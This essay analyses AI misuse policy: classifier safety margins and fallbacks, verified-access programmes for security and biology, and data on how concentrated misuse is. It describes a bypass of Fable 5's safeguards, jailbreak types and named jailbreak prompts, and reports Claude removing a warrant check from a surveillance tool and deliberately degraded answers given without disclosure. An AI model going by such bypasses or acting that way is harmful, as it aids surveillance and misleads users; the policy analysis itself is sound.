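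Some evidence also comes from the opposite direction. *Suicide epidemics* examined three periods in which gassing became a more common method, two in England and Wales and one in Taiwan. Counting men and women separately gives six cases, and the overall suicide rate rose in five of them. Among men in England and Wales, it rose from 22.1 to 28.6 per 100,000 between 1919 and 1935, and gassing accounted for all of the increase. A new and convenient method can apparently add deaths instead of just replacing other methods. The fear is that AI will likewise add to the total harm by giving people new means of causing it.

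Sri Lanka banned the most dangerous pesticides in stages, and its suicide rate fell by half. *An Urgent Need to Restrict Access to Pesticides Based on Human Lethality* reports no rise in suicides by other methods. *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* reports a rise, but a small one compared with the fall in suicides by poisoning. In *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025) reviewed 20 systematic reviews and concluded that several ways of restricting access to means of suicide are effective. They rated 12 of the 20 reviews as critically low in quality, so the general finding is more certain than the size of any particular effect.

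Car theft gives a more discouraging example. From January 1971, manufacturers fitted steering locks to all new cars in England. Pat Mayhew and colleagues compared the cars taken in London in 1969 and 1973:

| | 1969 | 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| New cars taken | 192 | 47 |
| Older cars taken | 725 | 871 |
| All cars taken | 917 | 918 |

Thefts of new cars fell by three quarters, but thefts of older cars rose by almost exactly the same number, so the lock didn't reduce car theft across London, at least in the first few years. This doesn't show that friction fails, because the lock didn't make theft harder for everyone. Most cars on the street had no lock, and thieves could see that. A safeguard on one company's model may have the same weakness if other companies' models lack it.

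The engine immobiliser, a later device that prevents a car from starting without the right key, has proved a more serious obstacle than the steering lock, which thieves learned to defeat fairly easily. It also turns on automatically when the driver removes the key, which helps because drivers often forget to switch on security themselves. AI developers can likewise turn safeguards on by default, which will protect more people than requiring each business customer to enable them.

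### Many people at small risk

Geoffrey Rose, a British epidemiologist, gave public health its best-known argument for measures that apply to everyone. In a 1985 article, he pointed out that a large number of people at small risk may produce more cases of a disease than the small number at high risk, on whom doctors naturally concentrate. One of his examples was Down's syndrome, which becomes much more likely as a mother gets older. Mothers under 30 each had a very low risk, but there were so many of them that they had about half of the affected babies, compared with about 13% for mothers aged 40 and over.

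Low-risk users can account for most misuse because there are so many of them. Suppose a service has a million users, with 10,000 at high risk of misusing it and 990,000 at low risk. If each low-risk user has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing the service in a given year, about 99 of them will. If the high-risk users are 50 times as likely to misuse it, about 50 of them will. Even a perfect list of the high-risk users would miss about two thirds of the misusers.

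In general, the low-risk group produces more cases when:

risk of a high-risk person ÷ risk of a low-risk person < number of low-risk people ÷ number of high-risk people

In this example there are 99 low-risk users for every high-risk user, so Rose's argument holds as long as the high-risk users are less than 99 times as dangerous. If they are 1,000 times as dangerous, 1,000 misusers a year come from the high-risk group and 99 from the rest. Low-risk users then account for only 9% of misusers, and a policy that burdens all low-risk users looks wasteful.

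The crime figures partly support Rose's argument, since the less active 90% of offenders commit about 59% of crimes. Some AI misuse is probably also spread across many people. Many might send an abusive message or invent a job reference if a model made it effortless, and investigators would notice very few of them.

Rose's argument requires most people to carry a small risk, so it doesn't apply to biological weapons. Almost everyone who asks a model about viruses has no chance of starting an epidemic, because they would never try. Blocking nurses' questions about viruses prevents no harm, however many nurses ask. Misuse is even more concentrated in a few people when measured by harm instead of by number of cases.

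A developer might still block everyone's biology questions, but it would need another justification. If nobody can pick out the few dangerous people, the only way to refuse them may be to refuse everybody, and the possible harm may be large enough to justify doing so. Anthropic used similar reasoning for Claude Fable 5.

### Claude Fable 5 and its safety margin

Fable 5 was much better than earlier public models at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic's tests suggested that it could also significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave a small group of trusted organisations Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the safeguards removed.

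The public version relies heavily on classifiers. According to SC Media, a security news outlet, a first stage checks the model's internal activity for signs of misuse, and a second stage makes the final decision on anything flagged. Anthropic sorts security requests into four groups. The first is prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware. The second is high-risk dual use, such as penetration testing, in which a professional attacks a client's system to find its weaknesses. At launch, Anthropic aimed to block this group too. The third is low-risk dual use, such as looking for flaws that other tools can already find. The fourth is benign use, such as ordinary debugging and installing security updates.

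An error-free classifier could block the first two groups and let through the rest. Real classifiers make mistakes, especially near the boundary. If Anthropic put the boundary exactly where the danger starts, every request wrongly let through would be dangerous. It therefore puts the boundary further back, among requests that are probably harmless, so that most requests let through by mistake are harmless. As a result, the classifiers block a large fraction of the low-risk group and even some benign requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

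The safety margin also limits the harm from some jailbreaks. A minor jailbreak gets a user some responses that the safeguards are meant to block, but not seriously harmful ones. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks.

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their method led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The controls barred access by foreign nationals, and Anthropic suspended the models for everyone because it couldn't check nationality in real time. Anthropic then found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested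 could write the same code. According to Anthropic, the method had unlocked only responses within the safety margin.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the method more than 99% of the time, and the models returned on 1 July. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding, which inconveniences ordinary programmers because of a bypass that gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get. Anthropic was under a lot of pressure to respond, and other developers will be too, so safety margins will probably grow after each public embarrassment, whether or not the danger has grown.

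### Why Anthropic blocked almost all biology

For earlier models, Anthropic had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It said it no longer trusted that approach because it was concerned about well-resourced groups seeking help with dangerous research, and because its models had become more useful for laboratory science. In one test, newer models were better than specialised models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Gene therapists need that skill to deliver treatments, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

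A classifier can't easily distinguish legitimate use from misuse based on the request. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic components of snake venom. A capable attacker can describe a dangerous project as ordinary research like this.

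Anthropic therefore launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It says the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months until it had a more precise classifier. The block mainly affected biologists, while programmers and accountants got the model sooner. This is hard to defend as fair to biologists, but they would not have had Fable 5 during that time under the alternative either.

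When a classifier fires, the system falls back to a weaker model and informs the user. At launch this was Claude Opus 4.8, which was already available to the public. Someone planning an attack therefore loses the uplift from Fable 5 and gets only help that was available before it launched. An honest user still gets a decent answer, which is much better than a refusal. This makes a large safety margin more tolerable, although the fallback helps least with advanced research, where the difference between the models matters most.

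When users asked for help with training advanced AI models, Anthropic at first reduced the quality of the answers without telling them. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes the backlash, after which Anthropic switched these requests to the visible fallback. Hidden friction has an advantage, since an attacker who doesn't know that a safeguard has fired won't start looking for a way round it. But honest users can't tell whether a bad answer means that the model is restricted or that their question was hard, and they may act on that answer.

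### How the boundary moved

The blanket block on biology lasted about two months. Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what its biology classifier should catch, described the harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier on new examples. It also checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. The update, released in August, cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. People could now ask Fable 5 about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so professional biologists gained much less than patients and students.

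In the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic moved the security boundary to let the public model look for software flaws, but not write code to exploit them. It had already argued that defenders gain more than attackers when someone finds a flaw and reports it responsibly. The biology update mostly reflected a classifier that was better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones, while the security change also reflected a different view of what the public should be able to do. A better classifier can stop blocking homework, but developers still have to decide whether a stranger should get help with penetration testing, so better technology alone may not make friction painless.

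### Determined misusers

The obvious objection is that friction stops only casual misusers. A serious attacker will rephrase the request, look for a jailbreak or split the work into innocent-looking requests, while everyone else puts up with the inconvenience.

A serious attack takes many steps, which weakens the objection. If an attacker needs useful answers to ten separate questions, and each has a 70% chance of getting past the safeguards, the chance of all ten getting through is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. A filter that fails most of the time can still stop most long projects. But this assumes the attacker gets only one try at each question. With three independent tries at each, the chance of getting all ten answers rises to about 76%. A universal jailbreak would be worse, because the same trick would work on every question.

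Friction is therefore much more effective when something, such as rate limits or account-level enforcement, restricts the number of tries. Anthropic does not expect to prevent every universal jailbreak, but it aims to make jailbreaking slow and difficult enough that it can detect and stop jailbreaks before anyone uses them at scale. On this view, safeguards don't need to defeat a determined attacker by themselves, as long as they force the attacker to act conspicuously enough for somebody to notice.

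Some evidence suggests that breaking Fable 5's safeguards takes real effort. Before launch, Anthropic offered rewards to outsiders who could find a universal jailbreak, and more than 1,000 hours of testing produced none. But the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one in a brief initial test, and attackers will have far longer. Ekblom has described crime prevention as an arms race. Car thieves eventually learned to beat the steering lock, and a classifier trained in June is similarly unlikely to hold for years without updates.

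The gas story is less encouraging here than Clarke and Mayhew suggested. *Controlling Access to Suicide Means* explains that suicidal crises are usually short, so a delay can save someone's life by letting the crisis pass. A fraudster who loses an afternoon to refusals will still want money the next day. Friction should therefore work better on people who misuse AI in anger, out of curiosity or because it happened to be easy than on those who do it for profit. The shop thieves and joyriders show that friction can also work on calculating offenders, but only by making the crime not worth the effort, and a successful ransomware attack can bring in enough money to justify a great deal of effort.

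The more worrying version of the objection is that friction may deter honest users more than criminals. An engineer whom Fable 5 refuses to help with a security test has little reason to spend a week disguising the request, and will probably use a weaker tool or leave the test undone. A criminal who expects a large ransom has a strong reason to keep trying. Friction deters those who want the answer least, whatever their purpose, so the larger the safety margin, the more it may favour committed attackers over defenders. Anthropic's latest public model, Fable 5.2, keeps strong security and biology safeguards for everyone. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations doing beneficial work in those fields to apply for Mythos instead, so Anthropic has to find out who they are.

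## The case for verifying who may use dangerous capabilities

The same dual-use request can be routine maintenance or the first step of an attack, depending on who sends it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which an attacker can type as easily as the software's owner. A better classifier wouldn't help much, because the request doesn't contain the information needed to tell the two apart.

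Supporters of verified access conclude that the developer should check who is asking for dangerous capabilities. Honest professionals are much easier to find than criminals because they want the developer to know who they are. A penetration tester has an employer, clients and often a certificate, and will gladly provide proof of these so that the model stops refusing requests. With this approach, the developer doesn't have to search hundreds of millions of accounts for people who are trying to hide.

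A service can limit verification to people who want to use a dangerous capability. Suppose it has 100 million users, and 100,000 of them test security for a living. An identity check at sign-up would collect documents from 99.9 million people who will never need an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. A check only for access to exploits would involve 0.1% of users. Many countries regulate explosives this way. A quarry needs a licence to buy them, and most people never need to apply for one.

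### Where identity matters

A user's identity matters much more for some security requests than for others. The table applies the argument to the four categories Anthropic uses for Claude Fable 5.

| Category | Examples | What knowing the user would change |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Sabotaging a water system, building spyware | Little, because attackers gain far more than defenders |
| High-risk dual use | Getting past a login, moving from one hacked computer to the next | Nearly everything |
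| Low-risk dual use | Scanning systems open to the public, testing encryption | Little, because the work leans towards defence |
| Benign | Reading security logs, planning for disasters | Nothing |

Anthropic says that whether high-risk work, such as penetration testing, is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and under what authorisation. It planned to block this category of work in Fable 5 only until it had better ways to restrict access to people it knew to be trustworthy.

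In practice, some techniques don't fit neatly into one category. Anthropic put techniques for evading antivirus software in the prohibited group because real attackers use them so often, but it concedes that defenders regularly use them too. Companies need someone to try to evade their antivirus software to find out whether it works.

Some harmless work also ends up behind the identity check. Anthropic classed taking malware apart to study it as benign, but in the October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), it warned that its classifiers might interrupt this work and invited affected professionals to apply for verification. These analysts have to prove who they are because the classifiers are imprecise, and a more precise classifier would help them just as much as verification does. Anthropic's August update to its biology safeguards helped patients and students without requiring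 them to verify their identity.

Verification does little to prevent fraud. The romance scammers whom OpenAI banned mostly wanted translation and advertising copy, and no professional body can vouch for everyone who needs those. Verification works best for rare, skilled work, where people have employers and qualifications that can be checked.

### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

OpenAI began piloting Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. It's now part of a set of security products called Daybreak, and since August it has had two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins, and Daybreak Red is for advanced security testing and research into new flaws. Users without approval can still get help reviewing and patching code.

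OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives an idea of how much the tiers differ. OpenAI tested how often its models would respond to advanced requests, such as requests to bypass a login or chain several flaws together.

| Model and access in August 2026 | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
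| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue barely changed the result because it removed only the outer layer of screening. GPT-5.6 Sol still refused most of these requests because OpenAI had trained it to. For Red, OpenAI trained a separate model to refuse less. Blue can help a defender who is often blocked by the outer screening, but it's of little use to someone who writes exploits for a living.

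The effect of approval depends on the model. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, for instance, but the newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard safeguards unless the organisation has Red. GPT-6 Cyber, a more specialised model, requires another approval in addition to Red.

Organisations apply through an administrator. OpenAI may ask who they are, what security work they do and what they want to use the model for. It also considers whether they can strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Approved users can test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they can't pass their access on to customers. The model still refuses some requests, even under Red.

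Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI requires them to be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key. A passkey saved on a phone doesn't count. Anyone who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account permanently. The keys protect against stolen passwords, but they are awkward for automated systems. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* notes that if the rule extends to software connections, a person will have to use the key by hand at least once, which could cause outages.

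### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's programme had one level of access until October 2026, when the company divided access into three levels. The table follows the current version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it unlocks | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that a flaw is real | Penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Testing critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
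| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

An individual applying for Defense Access needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. All applicants also describe their security work.

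Red Team Access also requires evidence of competence. A testing firm can show a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either can still qualify if it has been a registered business for at least a year, has published information about its testing services, employs at least two certified testers, and can supply a recent client reference or redacted report. The organisation must also attest that it runs background checks and that staff use devices it controls. An applicant for Specialized Access must show that it has authority to test critical systems and explain what it can't do under Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government.

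The programme covers Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Mythos models. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data, attacks that knock services offline and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Its biology safeguards also stay on, so a verified hacker can't get help with a biological virus.

Approval initially covers only an organisation's own systems. A firm that tests other companies' systems has to apply again for permission to serve clients. Even then, its staff must operate the model and hand over only finished work that they have reviewed.

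### Biology

Biologists have had to wait longer. Anthropic has developed a counterpart for them, the Life Sciences Verification Program, with the US government. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced that the first participants had enrolled. At the time, Anthropic was offering discounted plans to academics who verified that they led a research group, but biologists and chemists who did so were still limited to the less capable Opus models.

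When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it said the programme would give access to the advanced biology abilities of Mythos 5.1, and that it expected to open enrolment to scientists soon.

OpenAI also considers only select institutions that already have service agreements with it, according to its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. It reviews their biosafety and security controls and what they plan to do. Approved institutions get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, though some blocks remain. OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards can cause a lot of friction for researchers doing beneficial work.

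The extra caution makes sense because nobody can undo an epidemic, whereas defenders can often repair the damage done by one wrongly approved hacker. But a university laboratory that hasn't bought a service agreement may be just as safe as one that has.

### When Anthropic couldn't check nationality

A developer that doesn't know who its users are may have to cut off all of them to comply with a rule that covers only some. This happened on 12 June 2026, when export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, the order took effect immediately and covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad. Americans lost access too, because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals.

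The government restored access first to organisations it could name and approve. On 26 June, it let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later, it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after almost three weeks without it.

This is a good argument for having some means of verification ready before an emergency, but a weaker one for the rule Anthropic would have used verification to enforce. Nationality is a poor guide to intent, and a working passport check would have kept out every foreign hospital and software company while admitting any American criminal. It might also have prolonged the controls, since the government would have faced less pressure to lift them if Americans had kept their access. And a government can more easily demand that a developer sort its users by nationality if the developer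 is already able to.

### Attackers who get approved

A passport check confirms a name, and a business registration confirms that a company exists, but neither shows what the applicant intends to do. A patient criminal group could register a company, wait a year and hire two certified testers, and a state intelligence service could do so easily. The people who approached American officials in the name of a Hong Kong consulting firm had already invented a corporate identity to get something less valuable than access to dangerous capabilities.

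We can use OpenAI's test results to estimate how much such mistakes matter. Suppose everyone applied, and Daybreak Red approved 90% of genuine professionals and 5% of attackers. Approved applicants would get answers to 95% of their advanced requests, and rejected applicants would get answers to 1.5%.

| Policy | Professionals' requests completed | Attackers' requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard safeguards for everyone | 1.5% | 1.5% |
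| The specialised model for everyone | 95% | 95% |
| The specialised model after verification | 86% | 6% |

Verification looks excellent compared with giving everyone the specialised model. Compared with keeping standard safeguards for everyone, it lets through about four times as many of the attackers' requests. Professionals gain enormously, so the exchange is probably still worthwhile for most security work. (The real gap would be smaller if attackers can jailbreak the standard model, since OpenAI measured how it responds to plain requests.)

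The average also doesn't show how much an attacker gains from approval. Suppose an attack needs ten answers. An approved attacker whose requests each succeed 95% of the time has about a 60% chance of getting all ten at the first attempt. For an unapproved attacker with a 1.5% success rate per request, the chance is practically zero. A few wrongly approved attackers could therefore do more damage than many unapproved ones sending the same requests.

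Developers respond by continuing to monitor people after approving them. OpenAI relies on monitoring, legal declarations and limits on approved uses, and it acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk. Anthropic requires data retention by default and can withdraw access at any time. It also caps the number of users in its higher tiers and admits only people on the team named in the application. These measures should deter an employee with a career to lose, but they will deter a foreign intelligence officer much less. Several of the security requirements also depend on the organisation's own word that it meets them.

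The 5% in the example is a guess. Good data could show how often approval goes wrong, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's programme pages give no figures for applications approved or refused, or for approved users later caught misusing a model. One of the few outside accounts comes from a researcher at AppSec Santa (2026), a software security website. Anthropic's safeguards blocked the researcher's work one morning, and its programme approved the researcher that afternoon. Such a fast decision spares honest applicants a long wait, but it leaves little time to detect dishonest ones.

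### Who gets left out

Stricter checks would keep out more attackers, but also more well-intentioned people with little paperwork, especially independent researchers. In August, OpenAI described both Blue and Red as open to approved individuals. It now takes individual applications only for Blue, though it has made some exceptions. Anthropic likewise limits individuals to Defense Access. A freelancer who develops exploits to report flaws may be as skilled and honest as anyone at a large firm, but can't apply for the tier that covers the work.

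People in poorer countries face further obstacles. A paid plan and a physical key cost more relative to local wages, and a small local firm may have no certified testers. Some people can't apply at all, because OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. *OpenAI imposes passkey rule for high-risk ChatGPT users* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the company has also restricted access for higher-risk organisations and jurisdictions. Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment and whether someone could force the applicant to hand over its access. These are reasonable concerns about a company in an authoritarian state, but a hospital there didn't choose its government and still has to defend itself against attackers.

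Anthropic's most promising reply is to give defenders the model's output without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the danger comes from direct access, because a malicious user can steer the model towards an attack. A product can instead run Mythos 5 in the background and return only a list of suggested repairs, so that a hospital can get its software fixed without anyone there being able to ask the model for an exploit.

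Anthropic has put Mythos 5 into its own code-scanning product in this way and is working with security companies to do the same in theirs. At launch, Anthropic's scanner was available only to Enterprise customers. The company also created a $35 million fund of Claude credits for securing open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Making this software safer helps everyone who uses it, including people who would never pass verification. These measures don't help freelance exploit developers, whose work requires the direct access that Anthropic wants to restrict.

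### What applicants reveal about themselves

Verified access also reduces applicants' privacy. A developer that checks identity can connect a real name to months of sensitive questions. Security researchers have particular reason to object, because their conversations may describe flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Anyone who stole those records could use them to break into the affected systems.

By default, Anthropic's programme requires data retention and human review of automated safety flags. Anthropic's retention exemptions and planned customer-held storage can also cover an approved organisation's internal work, which would answer much of the objection for a bank. An independent researcher is less likely to have either option and may have the most reason to stay anonymous, for example because a company has threatened to sue over a discovery.

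Supporters can reply that this burden falls only on people who apply, and that anyone can choose not to apply and keep using the ordinary model. That's a good reply as long as the ordinary model remains useful for their work. It weakens each time a developer requires the check for another common task, because a professional whose competitors all have access can't easily refuse to hand over a passport.

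### Letting developers decide who is legitimate

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations spending two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model. By early June, Anthropic had extended access to more than 200 companies and governments. Security firms compete partly on how quickly they find flaws, so a developer that gives one firm access but not its rival may decide which of them wins the next contract.

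The developers also have a commercial interest in selective access because, as Axios notes, it lets them sell their most powerful models while keeping dangerous abilities from the public. OpenAI says that buying its products doesn't guarantee approval, but large customers usually have account managers to help them, while an individual whom OpenAI turns down may learn very little about why. Its support staff can't override a verification decision or give details of the checks behind it.

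Companies sometimes make mistakes when verifying users. OpenAI withdrew some individual users' access to Daybreak Blue after finding a fault in its verification process. It apologised and told them to reapply, but didn't promise to restore their access. An applicant whom Anthropic refuses can reapply after seven days, ideally with better evidence. Reapplying is useful if the first application lacked a document, but the same company makes the decision again.

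Governments could decide who gets access, and the US government already helps to do so for Anthropic's highest tier. It would be more accountable than a company to American voters, but not to a defender in Kenya, and the June order gives no reason to think it would draw finer distinctions. An independent body might be fairer to both, but it would still have to decide whether to trust people whose work looks like crime, and to explain its wrong decisions.

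## How concentrated AI misuse is

Nobody has published a curve showing how AI misuse is distributed among misusers. The crime figures cover ordinary offences, and hacking or fraud with a language model may not follow the same pattern. AI developers have published counts of banned accounts, scores for how worrying some of those accounts were, and detailed reports on a few of the worst cases. Academics have counted requests and uploads on public websites. We can learn something from these sources about how active misusers are, but not how much of the harm the worst tenth cause.

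### The 832 banned accounts

The most detailed data on hacking come from Anthropic. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic's automated safeguards and investigators found these accounts. The study excludes banned accounts that lacked enough detail about what the user had done. For each account, the researchers summarised the activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a database of the techniques attackers use. This produced 13,873 observed actions, such as writing malware or stealing passwords.

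Accounts averaged about 17 actions each, and the median account used 16 techniques. If a few accounts had most of the actions, the average would be far above the median. Skill also made little difference. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Misuse hardly looks concentrated by this measure, but the measure seems to capture the variety of a user's activity, not its volume. Someone who sent one phishing email could count the same as someone who sent a million.

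Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three components: how threatening the user was, how much Claude contributed to the harm the user asked for, and the actual or potential impact. Risk analysts more often multiply such factors, which makes the score zero if any factor is zero. The team added them so that the score would still flag someone who had built working malware but had no known victim.

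The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise, but they also saw more people with low or moderate skill using Claude for live operations, not just to prepare for them.

The best marker of a high-risk account was lateral movement, which means moving from one hacked computer to others in the same network. The 54 accounts that used Claude for this had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The user's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, and the number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the score, so each accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in risk. Skill is therefore a poor way to spot dangerous users, but these figures don't measure how much of the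 harm those users do.

### Why a score out of 100 can't show who does the harm

It would be natural to treat the high scorers as the few who do most of the damage, and to add up their scores to see how much. The arithmetic doesn't allow it. If every account in the worst tenth had the maximum score of 100, their share of all the points would be:

10% × 100 / 46.8 ≈ 21%

Even if the worst tenth had done all of the harm, they could have at most 21% of the points. By comparison, the most active tenth of offenders commit 41% of crimes.

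One reason is that scores are capped at 100. A group that Anthropic stopped in November 2025 scored 100 after it broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, and a group that cut off a continent's electricity would get the same score.

Adding the components also makes the differences between attackers look smaller. Suppose one attacker gets 30 points on each of the three components and another gets 10. Their totals are 90 and 30, so the first looks three times as bad. Multiplying the components, as in the formula for expected harm, would make the first look 27 times as bad. Guru and colleagues don't present the score as a measure of damage. They designed it to show which cases most deserve defenders' attention, and it seems reasonable for that purpose.

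The sample of accounts may lack many people who did very little, because accounts that Anthropic caught after a few messages probably didn't leave enough detail to be included. It also lacks everyone Anthropic failed to catch, who may include some of the most careful and harmful attackers. Both omissions would make misuse look less concentrated than it is, but nobody knows how large either is.

The number of accounts involved in misuse does not always match the number of people. Anthropic describes one person in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. It also found a reseller who served more than a dozen unrelated customers through a single account.

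### How much one operator can do

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, which describes individual operations, is more informative about harm. The table shows how much their known reach varied.

| Operator | Use of Claude | Known reach |
|---|---|---|
| A French-speaking hacktivist | Breaking into political parties, media outlets and their suppliers | 42 organisations targeted, at least 14 breached |
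| A consultant in Mali | Building a surveillance platform for state intelligence | About 25 million SIM cards |
| A Chinese app studio | Running over 4,700 fake dating personas | At least 25,000 people in two weeks |
| A French advertising agency | Writing at least 8,913 articles for fake news sites | Little visible engagement |
| A political marketer in Kenya | Writing tweets in batches of 50 | Nobody outside its own network |

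The hacktivist worked alone and paid nothing for the AI, because the campaign ran for a month on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. They also built a search engine for leaked personal data, loaded it with tens of millions of records, and published a version that let anyone search by name for people linked to a political movement.

It is harder to say how much harm the consultant in Mali did. The platform covers all three of the country's mobile operators, and at the consultant's request, Claude removed a warrant check from the part that writes dossiers on people. The consultant wrote the software, but the intelligence service decides whom to spy on. Misuse looks much more concentrated if we attribute all of the resulting harm to one Claude subscriber than if we divide it among the officials who use the platform.

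The last two rows show why the amount of text a misuser generates is a poor measure of harm. The advertising agency published thousands of articles in about 20 languages, but hardly anyone seems to have read them. A developer that ranked misusers by output would put the agency near the top, even though the hacktivist did far more damage.

Anthropic warns that these cases aren't typical misuse. To calculate such operators' share of the total harm, we would also need to know how much harm everyone else did, including thousands of people whose misuse was too ordinary to write about.

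The report comes closest to showing how misuse is distributed among actors in its data on rival AI laboratories copying Claude's abilities. Anthropic attributes about 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, 23 million to Moonshot, 12 million to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Zhipu and 400,000 to Xiaomi. Alibaba accounts for about 80% of this total, but the counts cover periods ranging from two weeks to about three months, and its share of exchanges per day is a little over half. That is still a large share for one company, but large technology firms are a poor guide to how scammers or stalkers behave.

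### Public chat logs

Researchers outside the AI companies can't see who is behind most conversations, but a few collections of chat logs are public. For *WILDCHAT*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered people free access to ChatGPT's models if they agreed to have their conversations published. Users didn't need an account, so the team estimated how many there were from their IP addresses, which identify internet connections. The team collected about a million conversations from 204,736 addresses.

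Two automated tools checked the messages, and 10.46% of users' messages were flagged as toxic by at least one of them. That figure is a poor estimate of misuse, because 88.51% of the messages that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged were sexual, and many were presumably erotic stories that harmed nobody.

Jailbreaks are somewhat closer to misuse, because a user who tries one is at least attempting to get around the rules. Zhao and colleagues counted how often people used seven popular jailbreak prompts:

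| Prompt | Uses | Users | Average uses per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narotica | 3,903 | 211 | 18 |
| Do Anything Now | 2,337 | 531 | 4 |
| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 294 | 6 |
| EroticaChan | 883 | 88 | 10 |
| 4chan user | 408 | 56 | 7 |
| Alphabreak | 356 | 72 | 5 |
| JailMommy | 274 | 45 | 6 |

At most 0.6% of all users tried any of these prompts, even assuming nobody used more than one. The averages are more useful for judging concentration among those who did, since they show that people reused prompts that worked for them. But an average of 18 uses for Narotica could mean that everyone who tried it used it about 18 times, or that a few people used it hundreds of times.

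Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) give good reasons not to trust a full curve drawn from the logs. They compared a later, larger version of WildChat with the conversations of about 12,000 Microsoft Copilot users and found that WildChat overrepresents highly proficient users and contains a lot of traffic that looks automated.

They also tried to remove shared addresses by dropping any with an implausible number of conversations, or with conversations from too many countries or states or in too many languages. These 3,099 addresses were about 0.2% of the total but had 21% of the conversations. Many were probably offices, universities or proxy services, so treating each address as one person would have made them look like a small group of very heavy users.

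Ordinary use is also uneven in the Copilot data, where most people used Copilot on only a few days and a small number used it on many. Someone who uses a chatbot every day has more chances to misuse it than someone who uses it once a month, so misuse would be somewhat concentrated even if every conversation were equally likely to be harmful. A developer that looked for the accounts with the most violations might mainly find its most frequent users.

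### Deepfakes and shared jailbreaks

The best comparison with the crime figures comes from Civitai, a website where people share image-generating models. Users can post bounties, which are paid requests for images or models. In *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) collected 4,847 bounties and found that 323 were for deepfakes, realistic fake media of real people. They then ranked the people who posted these requests by how many each had posted, as criminologists do with offenders.

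An older study, *Deepfake Videos in the Wild* (2021), gives a similar figure for channels that posted deepfake videos on Bilibili, a Chinese video site. All of these figures leave out people who did none of the activity being measured.

| Activity | Share from the most active 20% |
|---|---|
| Crimes | 58% |
| Deepfake requests on Civitai | 56% |
| All safe-for-work requests on Civitai | 53% |
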